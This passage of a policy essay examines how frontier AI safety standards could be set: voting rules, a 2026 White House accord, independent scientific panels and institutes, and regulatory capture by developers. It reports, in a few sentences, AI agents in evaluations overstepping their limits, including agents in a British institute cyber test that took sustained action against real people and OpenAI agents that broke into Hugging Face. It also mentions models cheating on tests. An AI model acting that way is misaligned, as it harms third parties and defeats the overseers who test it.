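The EU and China kept their bans. The vote still mattered, because Codex standards are a benchmark under World Trade Organization rules for whether a country's food restrictions are justified. Codex had also approved limits for growth hormones in beef in 1995, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada relied on those limits in a trade dispute against Europe's hormone ban, and Europe kept the ban even after losing.

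In both votes, the majority adopted a more permissive standard than the objectors wanted. Majority voting can override the most cautious party as easily as the least cautious. On a frontier AI council, members that wanted cheap access to models might outvote the countries most worried about the risks. After a narrow vote, the losing side also knows that almost half the members agree with it, which makes defying the result easier to defend.

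### A nuclear amendment that became a declaration

Two years after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. The amendment would require new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated the surrounding land for a long time. For plants already in operation, "these objectives shall also be applied", which could have meant expensive rebuilding in countries with many old reactors.

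The United States and Russia were among the opponents. If consensus failed, the treaty allowed a special conference to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority. But the amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it, and only after three-quarters of all parties had done so. Winning the vote might therefore have changed nothing at the reactors that most concerned Switzerland.

In February 2015 the conference in Vienna could not reach consensus on the amendment. Instead, it adopted by consensus the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which isn't legally binding. The declaration kept most of the objective for new plants. For existing plants, it called for regular safety assessments and for improvements that were "reasonably practicable or achievable".

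| | Swiss proposal | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Must be designed to avoid long-term contamination | Similar objective |
| Existing plants | The same objective applies | Reasonably practicable improvements |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that ratify | None |

This is close to what Underdal's law predicts, although the declaration had some value because countries agreed to report on how they applied it at later review meetings, which let other governments ask awkward questions. The EU had also put a similar objective into binding law in 2014, but member states applied it in full only to new plants and used it as a guide for reasonable improvements to old ones.

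Existing AI models could pose the same problem as existing reactors. A developer might accept strict rules for its next model but refuse to withdraw or retrain the one that earns its income.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six rival companies signed a safety text that became known by two names. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, signatories and duties match, so the two names almost certainly refer to one document.

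Each company agreed to put four "layers" of control in place:

- Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They would also ensure that models did not break into computer systems.
- An internal team would check that the controls worked and that the company fixed any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment of the controls.
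- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improved, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

These are sensible arrangements, and the outside audit goes beyond what some of the companies had promised before. But the accord sets no compute figure to define a frontier model, no test, no score at which a duty begins, and no safeguard that must follow a bad result. A developer could therefore comply fully while setting its own threshold as high as it liked. Each company reports to its own board and has no duty to publish the reports or send them to a regulator. The companies have also not agreed how to settle disagreements when they meet to update the standards.

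Enforcement is also missing. Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to uphold the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But under the four layers, each company polices itself with the help of an auditor it has chosen, and rivals have no right to inspect anything. American consumer law might allow a case against a company that publicly broke its promise, but Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when naming the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

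The companies added deadlines after a meeting with White House officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

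The January standards will be more informative than the accord itself because they will show whether the six companies have written one common minimum or six separate policies with no common standard. To write a common minimum, the companies will have to agree on how strict it is, and any of them can refuse.

The text looks like a lowest common denominator. It sets no limit on the pace of frontier development, although some of the same executives had earlier called for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it but stressed that it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

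It is harder to say whose reluctance set the limit. The least ambitious party could equally have been one of the companies or the president, who also signed and who opposed new legislation. Without earlier drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell which proposals failed or who rejected them.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code and xAI accepted only its safety chapter, yet both signed the whole accord. The code also covers copyright and is backed by law, so strictness was not the only difference between them. Still, Meta behaved much like the licensee that leaves when the rule rises above 4. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the American approach as a path toward self-regulation, though Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

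### Paying the reluctant party

Underdal's law assumes that parties judge a measure only on its own merits, so a payment or a concession on another subject can change the result. Suppose each point of distance between the rule and a licensee's ideal costs that licensee $1 billion. Raising the rule from 3 to 5 costs the least ambitious licensee $2 billion. The licensee with an ideal of 4 neither gains nor loses, and the other three gain $2 billion each. Those three can pay the least ambitious licensee $2 billion from their combined gain and still have $4 billion left.

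Payments could not raise the rule from 5 to 7, because the change would cost three licensees $2 billion each and gain the other two $2 billion each, too little to compensate the three. In this example, unanimity with payments leads to the same rule as repeated majority votes, 5, but no licensee has to accept a loss.

Compensating licensees for agreeing gives each of them a reason to sound reluctant. Compensation also works better between governments that trade in many things than between companies, whose payments to one another might break competition law. Help with security or testing would be safer to offer than computing power, which a rival could use to train a more dangerous model.

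### Different duties and strict small groups

The parties could also each accept different duties. Michael Gilligan argued in a 2004 article that the conflict between broad and deep agreements depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can commit to different levels, adding a reluctant member need not weaken what the others have promised. The licensee with an ideal of 2 might accept 3 while the rest accepted 5.

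Giving some firms lighter duties works less well among direct competitors, because those firms can release their models sooner and the others may then refuse the heavier duties. A standard could reduce this problem by tying duties to what a model can do, so that a firm far behind the frontier has lighter duties until it catches up. The difference would then be based on risk, whereas giving a leading firm lighter duties because it was unwilling to accept the full ones would reward it for holding out.

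Another approach is to start with the most ambitious developers and admit others later. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group formed this way can end up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everybody from the start. In the five-licensee model, those with ideals of 5, 7 and 9 could agree on a rule of 6. The licensee with an ideal of 4 would rather join than see the whole industry stay at 1, because 6 is closer to its ideal. Once it had joined, it couldn't weaken the rule without the others' consent. The licensee with an ideal of 2 would stay out unless membership brought it some other benefit.

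European governments used both methods against acid rain. In 1984 ten countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%, and a year later 21 signed a treaty with the same target. Britain, one of the largest polluters, refused. A second treaty in 1994 set different targets for different countries, based partly on how much pollution the affected soils and lakes could absorb. Britain signed it and accepted an 80% cut by 2010.

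The club may deserve only part of the credit. Several early members were already on course to meet the 30% target, and British power companies were replacing coal with gas for commercial reasons. Sulphur was also an easier subject than frontier AI, because Sweden's lakes benefited from German cuts whatever Britain did, and no country could win a decisive lead by polluting more. A small group of cautious AI developers would have to worry that firms outside the group might overtake them.

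### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts. In the Council of the EU, most laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so neither large nor small countries can simply outvote the other group. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has used a similar rule for developed and developing countries.

For frontier AI, the two groups might be American-led and Chinese-led licensees. The effect would depend heavily on who was in each group. Suppose one group contains the licensees with ideals of 2 and 4, the other contains those with 5, 7 and 9, and a proposal needs more than half the votes in each. Both members of the smaller group must then agree, so the ceiling falls back to 3, as if every licensee had a veto. If the licensee with an ideal of 7 moves to the smaller group, two of that group's three members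 are enough to pass a proposal there, and the ceiling rises to 7.

Double majorities therefore reassure two blocs that neither can dictate to the other. They do little to raise standards when one bloc has only one or two members, which could well be the case among frontier developers.

### What consensus is good for

The best reason to seek a nuclear-armed state's agreement is that no court or police force could make it obey a vote on AI safety. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaties, partly because they negotiated the terms and would not have signed terms that went against their interests. They also argued that violations result more often from vague text or a lack of capacity than from deliberate cheating.

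Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disputed that reading in 1996. They argued that states may comply so well because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. In the model, a unanimous rule of 3 would get excellent compliance. Four of the five licensees want to do more than it requires, and the fifth either slightly prefers 3 over 1 or is indifferent between them. A high compliance rate would be a poor measure of how much the rule had improved safety.

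An experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, published in 2010, separates the effect of taking part from the effect of choosing an easy rule. Students played a prisoner's dilemma in small groups and voted on whether to penalise players who didn't cooperate. A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or impose its own choice. The penalty increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers allowed for how each student had voted. This suggests that people respond better to a rule their own group has made. But the groups chose by majority, so the result supports giving licensees a say and doesn't show that each needs a veto. The result also may not hold for companies and governments with trillions of dollars at stake, since the students were playing for small sums.

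A veto also has the advantage of protecting both strict and weak rules. If the five licensees somehow adopted a rule of 7, a unanimity requirement would stop the three least ambitious from lowering it to 5, while simple majority voting would not. Consensus also gives drafters a reason to listen to a lone objector, who may be the only one who has noticed that a test is unsafe to run or easy to cheat.

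Codex and the nuclear convention both try to keep these benefits by asking members to seek consensus first and allowing a vote if that fails. The possibility of a vote can change the bargaining even if nobody calls one. A licensee whose ideal rule is 2, for example, would do better to accept 4 by consensus than to risk a four-of-five vote that sets the rule at 7. The threat of a vote is weak, however, if everyone expects the outvoted party to leave, or if a new rule binds only those who ratify it, as the Swiss discovered in Vienna.

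## Handing decisions to independent scientific bodies

When licensees vote on a rule, each starts from how strict it would like the rule to be. They could instead ask independent scientists how strict the rule needs to be, and agree beforehand how much weight to give the answer. This is a form of delegation, in which the parties give another body the power to advise on, write or adopt standards.

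### Four degrees of delegation

The five licensees have ideal stringencies of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The current rule is 1, and an expert panel concludes that it should be 6. The outcome depends on what the licensees have agreed to do with that conclusion. In the first two rows of the table, they still need a unanimous vote to change the rule.

| Degree of delegation | Outcome when the experts say 6 |
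|---|---|
| Report: experts describe the science | At most 3, the highest rule all five accept |
| Comply or explain: the parties adopt the recommendation or publish their reasons for refusing | 6 if refusing is costly enough, otherwise at most 3 |
| Adopt unless rejected: the recommendation takes effect unless three of the five vote it down | 6 |
| Decide: experts set the rule | 6 |

A report leaves every licensee its veto, so licensees give up almost nothing. They gain a common set of facts, which helps if they disagree about the danger. A developer that won't sign because it thinks the risk is small might change its mind if scientists it trusts find otherwise. A report does much less to persuade a developer that accepts the danger but objects to the cost.

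A duty to comply or explain discourages refusal by making licensees defend it in public. If each point of distance from its ideal standard costs a licensee $1 billion, the least ambitious one, whose ideal is 2, loses $3 billion when the rule rises from 1 to 6. It will refuse unless defending the refusal would do at least as much damage through lost customers, staff or political goodwill. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, ministers who set a five-year emissions limit that differs from the advice of the independent Climate Change Committee must publish their reasons. Governments followed the advice on each of the first six limits, although the committee often found their policies too weak to meet them. The method depends on an audience that can punish a bad explanation, which a state-backed developer in a country without a free press may not face.

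When a recommendation takes effect unless a majority rejects it, opponents have to organise to stop it instead of waiting for it to fail. Only the licensee with an ideal of 2 prefers keeping the rule at 1 to raising it to 6, so the rule becomes 6. The experts could go as high as 9 before three licensees objected. An ordinary majority vote has the same ceiling, but here the experts write the proposal and an abstention counts in its favour. A ban on amendments also matters, because a majority that could rewrite the text would lower the rule to 5, the middle ideal.

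The US Congress used this method to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, which went ahead once the president had approved it unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Members could not amend the list to save a base in their own district. All four lists between 1991 and 2005 took effect. Congress kept control over whether to delegate again, and it later refused repeated Pentagon requests for another round.

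Letting independent experts decide gives rivals the strongest commitment to a standard. Suppose extra security is compulsory for any model that breaks into ten or more test networks, and Alder's new model breaks into eleven a week before its release. If the licensees set the threshold themselves, Alder will ask to raise it to fifteen, and Birch may agree because it expects to need the same favour next year. Both firms might have preferred a threshold that neither could move. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem in 1977, in which a policymaker who is free to choose again later often abandons a plan that was best when announced.

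Many governments responded to the same problem in monetary policy by making their central banks independent. In Britain, the Treasury sets the inflation target and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth, though countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to grant independence.

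Parties that hand decisions to an independent body can't quickly correct its mistakes, and they may resent a decision enough to disable the body. Rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body took effect unless every member objected, including the winner. The United States, unhappy with some of the rulings, blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear appeals. An independent body also can't stop a licensee from leaving. In the earlier example, the licensee with an ideal of 2 would leave under any rule above 4, whoever set it.

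### How radiation evidence becomes a dose limit

Several bodies share the work of setting and enforcing radiation dose limits. A United Nations committee reviews the evidence on health effects. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that chooses its own members, recommends limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes limits into its safety standards, which its board of governments approves. National regulators enforce their own versions.

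In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) cut its recommended limit on workers' radiation doses from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. (A millisievert measures a radiation dose by its likely harm to the body.) New studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors had raised the estimated risk of fatal cancer for a working adult to about 4% per 1,000 millisieverts. At that rate, someone who received 50 millisieverts every year for 47 years would have about a 9% chance of dying from the exposure, compared with about 4% at 20 millisieverts a year.

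The new limit entered the IAEA's standards and European law in 1996. The IAEA acted faster in 2011, when the ICRP recommended reducing the limit for the lens of the eye from 150 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. Its board approved standards containing the new figure five months later. The United States kept its older limits of 50 and 150 millisieverts, because neither the ICRP nor the IAEA can bind a national regulator.

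The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) can formally only recommend radiation dose limits, but most countries start from them, so a government that wants a different limit has to justify it. That influence rests on decades of trust. It also helps that a dose limit rarely favours one nuclear company over its closest rival, whereas a threshold for frontier AI could stop one developer and let its rival continue.

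### Food limits and the price of ignoring them

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) advised Codex on ractopamine, the livestock drug that split Codex members 69 to 67. JECFA's scientists serve as individuals, while the members of Codex are governments and the EU.

JECFA starts with the highest dose that causes no observed effect and divides it by a safety factor. For ractopamine, that dose was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, based on the small study of human volunteers. JECFA divided it by 50 and rounded the result down to 1 microgram per kilogram. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore safely take in 60 micrograms a day. A 300-gram portion of pork at the Codex limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram contains 3 micrograms, a twentieth of that.

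JECFA published a safe intake for the drug in 2004, but Codex did not adopt limits until 2012. The expert advice narrowed the dispute but did not end it, because governments could still argue about whether six volunteers were enough, or whether they wanted the drug in their food at all.

World Trade Organization rules then make Codex limits work partly like a comply-or-explain standard. A country whose food rules conform to Codex is presumed to be acting lawfully, and a country that wants stricter rules must justify them scientifically. A licensing regime could copy this by presuming that a regulator which follows the expert threshold is treating foreign licensees fairly. But it would make more sense for a safety regime to require the justification from whoever wants a weaker rule, rather than a stricter one.

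### Ozone panels and the climate summary

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its parties to consult expert panels at least every four years. The original treaty called for a 50% cut in the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, by 1999. The first panels reported in 1989 that the cuts would not stop the damage, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000. After another assessment, they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. The panels advised the parties but never had the power to change the treaty themselves.

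One of the Montreal Protocol's panels studies whether industry can do without a chemical, and at what cost. Its committees include engineers from companies that use or replace the substances. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson credits these assessments with much of the treaty's rapid tightening, because they showed which reductions were feasible and helped spread the means of making them. An AI panel could similarly test, for example, whether a licensee needs a year to secure its models' weights. But a frontier developer told to stop training may have nothing else to sell, unlike the makers of chlorofluorocarbons, who could sell substitutes.

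The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments more control over the report. Scientists write the long assessment, but governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The least ambitious government can therefore weaken the description of a problem as well as the response to it. Robert Stavins, an economist and lead author, wrote in 2014 that governments had removed almost 75% of the summary's draft text on international cooperation.

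The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full assessment, so governments find it easier to delete an inconvenient finding than to insert a false one. The procedure also makes it awkward for a government to dispute a sentence its own delegates approved. For a technical standard, that benefit seems too small to justify the risk of deletions, because a missing sentence about how a model cheats on a test could make the test useless.

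Ho and colleagues named the IPCC and the ozone treaty's scientific panel as models for a Commission on Frontier AI. The commission would build agreement on the opportunities and risks, and a separate organisation would set standards. They expected politics and the small amount of research available to the commission to be problems.

### The scientific panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI has to a general scientific assessment. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and it is led by Yoshua Bengio, who also helped chair the drafting of the EU's code. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say on the text. They found a yearly schedule too slow and issued two short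 updates in late 2025. The report makes no policy recommendations and has no legal force.

The United Nations set up its own panel in August 2025. António Guterres, the secretary-general, recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, as Minkara notes for the UN's information centre in Washington, and their terms run until February 2029. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans and a Russian among them.

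Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) said the panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate change. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments, the AI panel has members who serve as individuals. The panel's annual reports analyse existing research, so it does not need to test unreleased models, and it has no right to test them.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, but the United States, which has most of the leading developers, voted against them and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel's preliminary report, which the UN (2026) released on 1 July, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027.

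The EU's panel covers a smaller territory but is closer to the officials who enforce the rules. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The founding regulation, on EUR-Lex, provides for objective selection criteria and a public call for candidates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80% must come from the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area, with one to three from each country. They may not work for an AI provider as an employee or contractor during their term, and must declare their interests publicly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

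The EU's AI scientific panel advises the AI Office on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It can also issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. For example, a developer might train a very capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission could examine the model and still place it in the systemic-risk class, which would subject the developer to heavier duties.

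An alert gives scientists a formal way to start an inquiry that neither the developer nor a member state can veto, but it doesn't stop a release, and the Commission can decide to do nothing. The panel can also ask for information through the Commission, which may choose panel members to help evaluate a model. No other scientific panel on AI has a comparable legal way to get evidence from the companies.

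### The British and American institutes

Panels mostly review what others have found, while government institutes test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, created in 2023, grew out of a taskforce that was promised £100 million. It tests advanced models, does its own research and turns the results into what it calls "best practices, standards, and protocols". Its staff are public employees, and it has no power to license, fine or stop a developer.

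The AI Security Institute's plan of 12 October 2026 followed a promise by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to work towards standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. The institute argued that recent progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that dangers were appearing earlier, while developers were still building a model. It set out the technical practices it considered most urgent.

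Under this plan the institute only advises, and a developer that ignores its best practice need not explain itself to anyone. The best practice could become binding later if a standards body copied the text and a law or licence required it. Like the ICRP, the institute would then have shaped a binding rule without having the authority to make one.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, and tests for demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence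 (CAISSI)*. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements. Those with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISSI also has to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Those duties are reasonable for a national agency, but a Chinese licensee would not see an agency with them as a neutral expert body. CAISSI can test some Chinese models without any agreement because the developers publish the weights, and according to NIST, it has assessed models from DeepSeek and Z.ai this way. But these tests don't give a Chinese developer a reason to accept its verdict.

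| Body | Who chooses the experts | Access to unreleased models | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers named by governments | No right of access | None |
| UN panel | The General Assembly | No right of access | None |
| EU panel | The European Commission | Only through the Commission | An alert can lead to an investigation |
| AI Security Institute | The British government | Voluntary | None |
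| CAISSI | The US government | Voluntary | None |

All five therefore report or advise, though the EU's alert goes slightly further. Nobody has yet given an AI body the power to recommend a standard that rival developers must either adopt or publicly refuse.

### Is the science ready?

One objection is that experts can't set good limits with poor measurement methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford review (2026), found no stable scientific consensus in the field because the technology changes so quickly, and reported that new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. Many capability thresholds depend on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, but NIST's method for measuring it is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

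The evaluators have also had accidents. In a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, limited internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

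At the end of November the institute wrote to Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter, which Burnham read from to MPs in a session transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), also said it was "highly uncertain" how far AI would speed up its own development.

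The history of radiation limits is partly reassuring about relying on expert bodies. In 1934 the ICRP's predecessor recommended a daily limit that allowed roughly 500 millisieverts in a working year, 25 times the average annual limit the ICRP recommends now. Having an expert body early made later corrections easier, because regulators already relied on it for limits. But workers who trusted the first limit received doses that nobody would now permit. A weak AI threshold endorsed by scientists could create the same false confidence.

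Negotiators would have to rely on the same immature tests, and would have commercial reasons to read the results favourably. So immature tests are a stronger argument against letting experts fix a threshold for years than against using experts at all. The institutes already agree on some matters. Their international network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July, as reported in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A regime could let experts decide how to run a test, where agreement is growing, but have them only recommend the score at which a model becomes too dangerous. It could also give every threshold an expiry date, with stricter interim safeguards if no replacement is ready.

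### Who controls access and careers

Evaluators need access to companies' unreleased models, and for now they mostly depend on the companies to grant it voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. In September the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to publish a harsh report just before it needs the next model.

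*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the missing power of access among ten gaps in British law. It also warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. A licence could solve much of this by making access a condition of training. A purely national approach has limits, though, because a foreign government interrupted access in the September episode and most leading developers are in the United States or China. An international regime would also need governments to promise not to block the evaluators.

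The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence experts even when their access is secure. The companies pay more than government, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and an official who hopes to work for one may avoid offending it. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised a related case in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

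The EU bans members of its panel from having current ties to providers, which would rule out such an arrangement. The ban covers only their term of office, so it doesn't address the jobs they might hope to get afterwards. A waiting period of a year or two would help, but it would put off some candidates because the field changes so quickly. Better pay and longer appointments would also make experts less dependent on their next employer. Companies can also influence a scientific body through grants and sponsorship, and the conflict is harder to see when the money is spread over many small payments.

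None of these rules makes an expert fully independent, but the realistic alternative is negotiators who already work for the licensees. Evaluators who might later work for any of ten rival companies have mixed incentives, but they have less reason than Alder's staff to favour Alder.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most fundamental objection is that science can estimate a risk but can't show that people should accept it. From its data, the ICRP estimated a 4% lifetime risk at 20 millisieverts a year, but calling that tolerable for a nuclear worker required a judgement about how much danger a job may involve. JECFA's safety factor likewise reflects how cautious the committee wants to be.

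Setting an AI standard requires judgement about where to put the pass mark. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and evaluators can choose between two pass marks for the same test.

| Pass mark | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 |

The strict mark stops one more dangerous model and 22 more safe ones, so it is worth choosing if releasing a dangerous model is more than 22 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Experts can estimate every number in the table, but they have no special authority to judge how much worse one harm is than the other. Someone who expects a dangerous model to cause a pandemic will easily choose the strict mark, but a patient waiting for a drug that a safe model might help to discover could reasonably disagree.

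The usual reply is to divide the task, as Britain does with interest rates. Governments would state how much risk they accept, and experts would choose the pass mark that achieves it. If governments said that missing a dangerous model was 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the experts would choose the strict mark. When better tests arrived, they could recalculate the mark without governments having to renegotiate the accepted risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar split between a political council and a scientific commission.

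Elected politicians often prefer not to give such a number, because giving one means admitting that some harm is acceptable. If they ask only for "adequate" safety, the experts end up choosing the ratio themselves. The Commons committee insisted that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. But it also found that Britain had not defined acceptable harm or set any risk thresholds, so the country's experts have no target to work towards.

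With rival licensees, the governments would first have to agree on the number. That could be as hard as agreeing on the standard itself, but they would do it less often, and before they knew whose model was about to fail. They could also require the experts to explain their results publicly. When UK inflation is more than one percentage point from its target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why.

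## How leading developers can weaken the standards that bind them

A sensible threshold set by independent experts can still become ineffective, because licensees often choose the tests, supply the evidence and employ most of the people who understand it. Economists call it capture when a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it should bind. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because an industry cares intensely about its own rules while each member of the public has little at stake in any one of them.

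Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They look for evidence that a rule moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended and caused the move. A developer that asks for a lighter rule may know something the regulator doesn't, so the request alone is weak evidence of capture.

### Seven ways to weaken a rule

The simplest method is to set a threshold above any existing model's score. Suppose Alder's best model breaks into 8 of the 50 test networks, and Alder expects its next one to break into 14. A threshold of 20 sounds strict but wouldn't restrict either model. High thresholds can be legitimate, since some safeguards are necessary only for future models. A regulator can check whether this one is by asking Alder what new harm becomes possible at 20. Alder should be able to answer without mentioning its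 own scores.

A firm can also steer the standard towards a test it already passes. Until 2017, European regulators measured cars' fuel use on a gentle laboratory cycle, and manufacturers learned to tune their cars for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real-world carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 42% above in 2015, which means that much of the official improvement did not occur in real driving. An AI developer could get a similar result by persuading drafters to adopt a benchmark it already uses in training.

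If duties begin only when a developer releases a model, they don't cover models that only the developer's staff use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal evaluation. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. An exemption for internal use becomes more valuable as developers use AI to build the next models, because a company may never release its most capable one.

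When a developer assesses its own compliance, it also interprets the rule. If a licence requires "adequate" security before training continues, Alder's own staff decide what is adequate, and a strict interpretation delays their project. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that over the past year developers have backslid on safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted their own requirements.

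Slow procedures help a developer that can release its models without waiting for them to finish. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes a compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the government testing centre since renamed CAISSI. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If ten developers each released three models a year and the centre had the staff to test only twelve, eighteen models would reach the public without a completed test, all within the rules. The developers would also have little reason to lobby for a larger testing budget.

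Control of information is harder to detect. Developers mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that companies grant this access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A developer can benefit from this without lying, by leaving out a failed experiment from which evaluators would have learned where to look.

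Finally, the industry can pay or hire the people who judge it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this problem with Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argued that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for a job at the company, while one who earns a matching salary will depend on the same investors as the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

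### The packed vote in Allied Tube

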